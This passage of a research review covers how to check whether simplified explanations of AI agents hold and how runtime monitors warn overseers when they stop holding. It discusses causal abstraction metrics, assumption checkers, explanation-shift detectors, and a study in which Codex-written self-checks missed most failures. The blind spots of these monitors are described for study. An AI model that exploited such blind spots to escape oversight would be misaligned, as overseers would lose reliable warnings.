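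A perfect score isn't conclusive either. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, note that interchange accuracy checks only the final output, so an algorithm can score 100% while its intermediate steps are wrong. They tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, using both the known correct explanations and versions of them that they had deliberately broken. Only measures based on interventions reliably told the two apart, and only if the test also changed the parts of the system that the explanation left out. Leaving a part out implies that it makes no difference, and researchers often don't test that claim.

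#### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

Intermediate scores are the hardest to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm may be right about most inputs, or it may be a misleading account of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues met this problem in the middle layers of a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that added three numbers. The early layers held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 the network had the full sum. In the layers between, no description of the network as holding a partial sum was fully accurate.

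They responded by letting different algorithms explain different inputs. One candidate is a trivial algorithm that goes straight from the inputs to the answer. It is always accurate, because it makes no claim about the steps in between. The *strength* of a combined explanation is the share of inputs that it assigns to some other algorithm:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

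Strength means coverage, and a researcher can trade it for accuracy. For each algorithm, a program tests swaps between every pair of inputs. It then collects the inputs that swap most successfully, as long as their average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The program assigns the largest collection of inputs to the matching algorithm and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

The gain was clearest in a second task, where the network evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)." At a required accuracy of 100%, the single algorithms in one comparison explained at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while a combination explained 75%. Another combination explained 88%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, every candidate, single or combined, explained all the inputs. A lenient threshold can therefore make several rival explanations look complete and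 leave no way to choose between them.

The main drawback for an overseer is that the result is a list of inputs. A list is enough when there are only 64 inputs, or 1,000 as in the adding task, but the overseer can't tell from it which algorithm applies to an unlisted input.

#### Mapping where a hypothesis works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add that missing step. Their method takes an alignment with a middling score and looks for the inputs on which it works:

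1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment between a variable and some part of the network.
3. Draw an *interchangeability graph*, in which each point is an input. A line joins two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions. Then look for a large group of inputs in which nearly all pairs are joined.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

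Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are joined. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 of them can fail. Requiring a *clique*, in which every pair is joined, would be too strict because a single failed swap can disqualify an otherwise sound group. Finding the largest clique is also generally infeasible. The program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined, and returns the largest group it finds.

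Their first test uses a network that reads six symbols and judges whether a statement of the form "$A$ or $B$" about them is true. $A$ is true if the symbols differ within each of two particular pairs, and $B$ is true if the symbols in a third pair match. The researchers deliberately started with the crude hypothesis that some part of the network holds the final answer. At one early site, the hypothesis scored about 0.78.

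The graph showed that the well-explained group consisted mainly of inputs for which $A$ is false. For those inputs the final answer is $B$, so a part of the network that holds only $B$ appears to hold the answer.

A short calculation supports this reading. If the site holds only $B$, a swap replaces the first input's $B$ with the second's and leaves $A$ alone. The network then answers "first $A$ or second $B$," while the hypothesis predicts "second $A$ or second $B$." Each of the three comparisons is true half the time, so $A$ is true a quarter of the time. The two answers agree whenever the second $B$ is true, and otherwise only if $A$ is the same in both inputs:

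$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.25^2 + 0.75^2) \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the measured 0.78. An abstraction can therefore score well above chance even when it is wrong about what the network has computed at that point.

Li and colleagues recovered the whole structure of the statement by splitting the answer into $A$ and $B$ and repeating the process on $A$. They also trained two classifiers to predict a new input's group, one using the truth of the three comparisons and the other using features extracted from the network's internal state. The two classifiers largely agreed.

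In the second test, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the name by the position of the right sentence in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were joined. The hypothesis worked when the sentence was one of the first three or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between.

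In this case the scope fits in a short sentence that anyone can apply. Interchange accuracy on new inputs was 90% within that scope, and 98% on the inputs selected by a classifier that read the model's internal features. An overseer can't read the more accurate scope, and can use it only by running the classifier on every input. A description of where an abstraction holds has to be short for the same reason the abstraction does, and it loses accuracy in the same way.

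High accuracy within a group can also tell us very little. In the third test, the researchers looked for the part of another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that holds the main language of a city. The alignment scored only 14.3% on new inputs, but the graph showed an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an accuracy of about 98%. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so these successes show little more than that the swap did no damage. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the alignment doesn't capture language in general, but someone who saw only the 98% could easily think it does.

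The method discards every input that the network gets wrong, although mistakes are often what an overseer most needs to predict. The researchers also tested their classifiers on new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones. A classifier that identifies where an abstraction holds could fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks did. Li and colleagues add that they have mostly tried hypotheses with a single variable, and that large, accurate groups may be harder to find when several variables interact.

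#### Whether any algorithm can be made to fit

A deeper objection is that a flexible enough alignment between algorithm and network might make any algorithm appear to fit any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it can, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always leave the network in different internal states, and that for any given output, each layer has some internal state that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

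The proof assumes that every input leaves a distinct internal state, so the state identifies the input. An unrestricted alignment can therefore work out from the state what value the algorithm's variable should have, and treat that as the value stored in the network. After a swap, it only has to return an internal state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. Because the alignment itself computes the variable's value, the result gives no information about how the network reaches its answers.

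Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to," where the right continuation is "Juana." They tested an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With flexible, non-linear alignments, it perfectly matched language models, even untrained ones with random internal numbers. The untrained models had learned nothing, so the match can't be evidence of an algorithm inside them.

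The theorem doesn't apply to linear alignments, such as rotations. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of linear alignments rose during training roughly in step with the model's skill, as one would hope. But the researchers know of no principled way to decide how flexible an alignment should be. Networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear alignment would miss it. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may supply part of the answer themselves. Pîslar and colleagues searched for linear alignments, and Li and colleagues used either linear ones or whole internal states, so the theorem doesn't overturn their results, but it does show how much those results depend on restricting the alignments.

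Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its implications. In their view, a network matching an algorithm through a contorted alignment does implement it in a minimal sense, because the alignment shows how to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But such a match is a poor explanation, because people nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed.

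Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces match, because the pictures within each pair are the same. The child may be comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results. If so, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the first test didn't show that she was using this procedure. A network that uses the procedure should likewise be able to apply it to new symbols, whereas an alignment that works by looking up known inputs can't handle symbols it has no entry for.

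The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible alignments did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, and they too conclude that generalization should play a crucial part in judging an abstraction. Geiger and colleagues concede that the right restriction on alignments will probably differ between systems and tasks, so how to choose one in practice remains open.

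A developer can learn more by holding back a whole kind of input for testing than a random sample. Random test sentences with familiar names would have made the flexible alignments look excellent, but testing on unfamiliar names revealed their flaws. This method works only if someone thinks to hold back the right kinds of input, which for the CoinRun agent would have had to include levels with the coin moved.

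## Warning the overseer when an abstraction no longer holds

Advance tests will miss some situations, but a monitor running alongside the agent can still warn the overseer when conditions change. Four signals can trigger such a warning.

| Signal | What it needs | What it computes | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected action | The abstraction's prediction and the agent's action | How often recent predictions were wrong | After the agent acts |
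| Unfamiliar situation | The current state and the states behind the abstraction | How far the current state is from the recorded ones | Before the agent acts |
| Violated assumption | A list of assumptions and a test for each | Which assumptions fail now, and how similar past runs ended | Before the task starts, for some assumptions |
| Shifted explanations | A batch of new cases and access to the model | Whether the model's reasons differ from those in familiar cases | After a batch of cases has built up |

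### Unexpected actions

The simplest monitor compares each action with the abstraction's prediction. In the invented warehouse, "stops for obstacles" is wrong in 1% of encounters on dry floors and 60% on wet ones. If 2% of routes are wet from end to end, a single wrong prediction raises the chance that the robot is on a wet route from 2% to 55%. If the next prediction is wrong too, and errors on a route are independent, the chance is

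$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6^2}{0.02 \times 0.6^2 + 0.98 \times 0.01^2} \approx 98.7\%$$

Two surprises are therefore enough to identify a wet route, but by then the robot has twice failed to brake when the overseer expected it to. According to *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), behavior rarely reveals the reason for a failure, and users of self-driving cars may not be able to wait to see the consequences. A system could delay each action until it has made the comparison, but it still couldn't start comparing until the agent had chosen an action.

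This monitor also misses errors in the abstraction that don't yet affect the agent's actions. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, the abstraction "it goes for the coin" correctly predicts the agent's moves to the right until the agent passes the coin.

### Unfamiliar situations

A monitor can warn before the agent acts if it looks at the situation instead. One common method measures the distance from the current state $s$ to the nearest state $s_i$ in the data behind the abstraction:

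$$d(s) = \min_i \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s_i) \rVert$$

The function $\phi$ turns a state into a list of numbers, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The monitor warns the overseer when $d(s)$ exceeds a threshold.

Like the total variation distance, this measure depends on the chosen features. If $\phi$ leaves out the floor, no threshold will separate a wet aisle from a dry one. If it includes too much, harmless situations will look new. The threshold also causes false alarms. If a developer sets it so that 95% of familiar states pass, the other 5% will trigger warnings.

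### Violated assumptions

Engineers who know what an agent depends on can check those things directly. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues call this assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022). They tested it on a simulated robot that uses an overhead camera to find its way through a maze to a charger.

The robot has one program that draws a map, another that plans a path and a third that drives the wheels. The researchers listed the assumptions behind each program. The mapping program assumes, for example, that the robot is blue, the charger is red and nothing else in the maze has those colors. The planner assumes that obstacles stay still, and the driving program assumes that the robot moves straight when commanded to. For nearly every assumption, the researchers wrote a checker that reports at each step whether it holds.

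The robot then uses the results to predict when it will arrive:

1. It estimates its total time under normal conditions as $\hat{p} = t + 4|P| + 1.2\,\text{dist}(P)/v_{\max}$, where $t$ is the time so far, $|P|$ is the number of straight segments left, $\text{dist}(P)$ is their total length and $v_{\max}$ is the robot's assumed top speed.
2. It keeps a running average of each checker's results, in which the newest result has a weight of 0.7.
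3. It finds the 15 moments in past runs when the averages were most similar. One version also compares the robot's speed and progress.
4. For each of those moments, it divides the time the run really took by the normal estimate at that point, and multiplies the current estimate by the result.

Suppose the robot has traveled for 30 seconds and has three segments left, 50 meters in all, at a top speed of 5 meters per second. The normal estimate is 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 seconds. If a similar past run took twice as long as normal, the prediction based on that run is 108 seconds. The 15 predictions, with more weight on the closest matches, give a probability that the robot will arrive on time.

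In each of the four mazes, runs with more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. A predictor built from two mazes also distinguished success from failure early in runs through the other two. However, the researchers caused all the faults themselves by adding camera noise, distorting the image, or changing the robot's speed or steering, and they had written a checker for each of these.

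In a later paper, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, changed conditions partway through a task. When camera noise began after 60 seconds, the checkers reacted at once and the predicted chance of success fell. The method did worse in three other tests:

- **Missing checker:** Extra walls appeared in a maze and the robot began hitting one, but no assumption checker covered collisions. The prediction based on assumptions alone took about seven more steps to respond.
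- **Faulty checker:** A person kept moving a block whenever a robot arm reached for it. The checker for a changing environment didn't work as intended, so the prediction based on assumptions alone stayed too optimistic.
- **Unfamiliar damage:** A damaged wheel made the robot go in circles. The checkers noticed, but the robot still expected to succeed because it had no past runs with such severe damage.

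Measures of progress, such as the number of collisions so far, helped in the first two cases but were usually slower to react. For cases like the third, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment of whether the original assessment is likely to be correct. One input is the distance to the nearest training examples, so the second assessment partly depends on the same kind of measurement as a monitor for unfamiliar situations.

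The checkers and predictor took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the robot's own decision-making. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that a sophisticated agent can rest on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, and that capturing and validating all of them is generally difficult. This is even harder for a trained network, because nobody wrote its decision rules. The method also predicts whether the robot will succeed, while an overseer needs to know whether the abstraction still holds. These can differ, because a robot can succeed in a way the abstraction didn't predict or fail in a way it did predict.

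### Shifted explanations

A monitor can also check whether a model still gives the same weight to the same inputs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, do this with *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction among the input features. For a simple model that adds up independent features, the share of feature $j$ is

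$$S_j = a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's value, $\mu_j$ is its average and $a_j$ is its weight in the model. The monitor calculates these shares for a set of familiar cases and a batch of new ones, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the monitor reports no shift. Otherwise, the classifier's own weights show which features changed.

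Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the totals look the same as before, so a monitor that tracks only the model's outputs detects no change. The explanations of those outputs do change, because the first number now raises the prediction above average and the second lowers it.

Explanations can also reveal a change in how features combine. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two unrelated features, then gave it data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Each feature on its own had the same distribution as before, and with 50,000 cases in each set, tests of the separate features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the explanations did find one (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The comparison somewhat favors explanations, since calculating the correlation between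 the features would also have revealed the change.

A feature that the model ignores always gets a share of zero. This prevents needless warnings about changes that don't affect the model, but it's a serious blind spot for an overseer whose abstraction mentions that feature. If the CoinRun agent ignores the coin, moving the coin won't shift the explanations of its actions. The monitor would correctly report that the agent was working as before, even though the overseer's abstraction, "it goes for the coin", no longer predicted the agent's behavior.

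The method also tests a whole batch at once, so it can't flag a single dangerous case. Mougan and colleagues developed it for models that make single predictions from tables of data, and using it on an agent would require Shapley values for the agent's choices.

### How many warnings are false

Suppose the warehouse installs a detector that warns in 90% of encounters on wet floors and, by mistake, in 5% of those on dry floors. If a share $w$ of encounters happen on wet floors, the share of warnings that are right about the floor is

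$$\frac{0.90\,w}{0.90\,w + 0.05\,(1 - w)}$$

The table shows what happens in 1,000 encounters, assuming that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's behavior.

| | 2% of floors wet | 50% of floors wet |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on wet floors | 18 | 450 |
| Warnings on dry floors | 49 | 25 |
| Warnings that are right about the floor | 27% | 95% |
| Warnings after which "stops for obstacles" is wrong | 17% | 57% |
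| Encounters without a warning in which "stops for obstacles" is right | 98.9% | 93.4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of its warnings in the first are false. Dry floors are so common there that wrongly warning about 5% of them produces more warnings than the wet floors do. For 90% of warnings to be right when 2% of floors are wet, the detector could warn on only about 0.2% of dry floors.

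A warning that correctly identifies a wet floor may still be unnecessary, because the robot stops in 40% of encounters on wet floors. When 2% of floors are wet, an overseer who checks every warning makes about six checks for each wrong prediction caught. Checking every warning is worthwhile if missing a wrong prediction is worse than making six checks. The overseer still catches only about half of the summary's errors, since most of the rest occur on dry floors, where this detector isn't meant to warn.

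### Monitors for programs written by language models

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured missed failures and needless alarms in a more realistic setting. Language-model agents wrote programs that then ran on their own. The agents improved these programs over several rounds and wrote checks on the assumptions behind the programs' rules, much like the maze robot's checkers. The tasks came from the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that needs the right number of servers, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report.

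The researchers then changed the environment in ways that kept the task possible. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one change made the divers swim away from the submarine. The researchers counted a program as failing if its performance fell to less than half its original level.

They also built a general monitor that detects unfamiliar situations. It learns the normal ranges of recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a new run falls outside them. The table gives the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

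| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the general monitor | Harmless changes on which the general monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An assumption check in one Seaquest program missed a total failure. The check tested whether reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board by one. Once the divers swam away, the submarine never reached any, so rescues fell to zero, but the check never ran and raised no alarm. A monitor that waits for an abstraction's predictions to fail has the same weakness if the abstraction only predicts what happens after an event that no longer occurs.

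The general monitor caught most failures in the two arcade games and the online service, but it reacted to any change, including harmless ones. In AppWorld it missed most failures because the changes affected things it didn't record, such as the format of the data. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number did well in the first three tasks. It missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised an alarm on at most 11% of harmless changes. The rule couldn't be used in AppWorld because the programs there couldn't observe whether their reports were correct.

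Codex's results depended heavily on its instructions. When told that it would be called back for repairs only if a check broke, Codex wrote new Seaquest programs that missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for new programs written without that sentence. In AppWorld, the share missed fell from 95% to 0%. With the same instruction, programs by three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every Seaquest failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs.

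Apart from Seaquest, few independent programs had checks, so the percentages are uncertain. The alarms went to an AI agent, which had the capacity to investigate most of them. In the online service, the general monitor was a better choice than the program's own checks until each investigation was equivalent to losing 3.7 days of the program's work. A human overseer with many agents to watch might reach that point sooner.

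### Repairing an abstraction after the agent changes

Once an overseer knows that an agent has changed, the safest response is to retest it from scratch, but this may be slow. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) try to save time by testing only the parts of the description that may have changed.

Their descriptions list preconditions and effects for each action, like the capability descriptions of the *Zelda*-like game. In one example, a rover can collect a rock sample whenever its battery is at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this would struggle to collect enough samples.

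The method has three steps:

1. **Find what may have changed.** Compare a short record of the updated agent's behavior with the old description, and mark as unknown every entry that may be out of date.
2. **Test those entries.** As in Verma and colleagues' method, have the agent try the action in a simulator, in a situation where the possibilities for an entry predict different results.
3. **Update the description.** Discard the possibilities that the result contradicts, and keep all the unmarked entries as they were.

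New abilities are easy to spot because the agent does something the old description rules out. Lost abilities are harder to spot, because every successful action may still fit the old description. An overseer who sees a rover collect a sample with a full battery can't tell from this that it can no longer do so with half.

Nayyar and colleagues solve this by asking the agent to reach its goals in as few steps as possible. If the updated rover recharges before it collects a sample, its route will be longer than the shortest route under the old description. The program then finds the first action where the two routes differ and marks that action's entries for testing. An agent that often takes unnecessary steps would make this comparison unreliable.

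They tested the method on six standard planning problems, each time with a record of just ten actions. When half of the entries had changed, it needed an average of 61 queries for the largest problem, a version of the rover task with 402 entries. An earlier method that queries everything needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. For the smallest problem, the new method needed 6.5 queries and the earlier one needed 15.

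The shortcut achieves these savings by being less thorough. The earlier method eventually finds the correct description, but the shortcut tests only the entries that there is reason to suspect, so the description stays wrong wherever a change doesn't show up in the ten recorded actions. The participants who judged Solomon and colleagues' agents on one familiar board made a similar mistake. The shortcut also shares most of its assumptions with Verma and colleagues' program, and the old vocabulary must be able to describe the new behavior.

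### Whether people use stated limits

A correct warning helps only if the overseer acts on it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people, who identified fake hotel reviews, types of land in satellite images, or species of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and warnings about the AI's weaknesses.

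Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. For reviews, the difficult groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The warnings appeared only on the ten difficult cases and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case.

People with warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the review task (by about 14 percentage points) and the bird task (by about 8). But they were not significantly more accurate in any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. On the satellite image task, the three groups did not differ significantly, probably because people were about 90% accurate on their own.

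The warnings worked as intended for one pair of woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. On reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy in either difficult group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI. Yet a review could only be real or fake, so people told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have reached 80% accuracy by always choosing the opposite answer. An overseer may need to be told what to do as well as how often the AI fails.

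#### Teaching the limits in advance

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, told people when to use or ignore an AI. Their program looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, using examples from inside and outside it, and the description becomes a rule. People learned these rules before they started, saw recommendations based on them during the task, or both.

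In the first study, about 50 people in each group decided whether a blurred street scene contained a traffic light. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Help given | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI's answers | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI's answers and rules taught in advance | 82.6% | 74.4% |
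| AI's answers and live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI's answers, rules and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Teaching the rules significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), but not on exam questions. Live recommendations produced no significant improvement on either task, with or without the lesson. On exam questions, people who saw only the recommendations scored 5 points lower than those who saw just the AI's answers and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this drop weakly significant, but after correction (p = 0.101) it could easily be due to chance.

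They suggest that the rules added little to the exam task because GPT-3.5 was much better at it than people were, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty. All the groups with AI help also saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on several types of case. The card for the traffic-light task gave 90% for scenes with more than five lights and 62% for scenes with one to four. The study therefore measures what the lesson adds to a basic statement of limits, and the improvement over no statement might be larger.

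#### Saying "may" when the evidence is unclear

An abstraction can also mark which of its statements are uncertain. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) do this in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* for teams of robots that act without a central controller. Their explanations use "must" when one task always comes before another in the recorded runs, and "may" when the runs don't establish the order.

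In a search-and-rescue scenario, 21 people used these explanations to predict what four robots would do. They also used explanations from an older method that states only definite conditions. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three types of question (when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next). The difference was more than two standard deviations for each type. Participants also rated the new explanations higher and took no longer to answer with them.

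The word "may" can't account for all of the improvement, because the older method also explained each robot separately and combined the results, so it could leave out conditions that involved several robots or include irrelevant ones. Participants also answered only two questions of each type with each method. "May" is less useful when it applies to every condition. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the new method found 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones. The word also covers only uncertainty about the order of tasks in the recorded runs, so an explanation without it could still be wrong in a new environment.

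### Ignored warnings and needless distrust

People who see constant alerts may begin to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend limiting warnings to common or serious problems. In the warehouse with 2% wet floors, roughly three in four warnings are false, so ignoring one can be sensible. But an overseer who has learned to expect false warnings may still dismiss them after half the floors become wet, which is dangerous because 95% are then right. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants corrected their beliefs about an AI only about half as far as the evidence required, so this overseer might take a long time to adjust.

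Warnings could also make people distrust an agent where it works well, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, participants who saw warnings did not rate the AI as significantly less trustworthy or helpful. In Beggiato and Krems's study, drivers trusted their cruise control less at first when its description included problems that never occurred, but their trust rose as they used it.

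Cabrera and colleagues report an opposite tendency, for people to rely more on the AI when a case carried no warning. On ordinary hotel reviews, the group given warnings was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and the group shown only the AI's answers was about 14 points more accurate. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

Relying on the AI was the right decision in that experiment because the researchers had chosen the weak spots and put a warning on every one. In real use, a case may carry no warning only because the monitor doesn't record the feature that matters. If the warehouse robot also fails to stop when its load is heavy, a wet-floor detector will give no warning of this on dry aisles, and an overseer who is reassured by the lack of a warning will be less careful there, even when the load is heavy.
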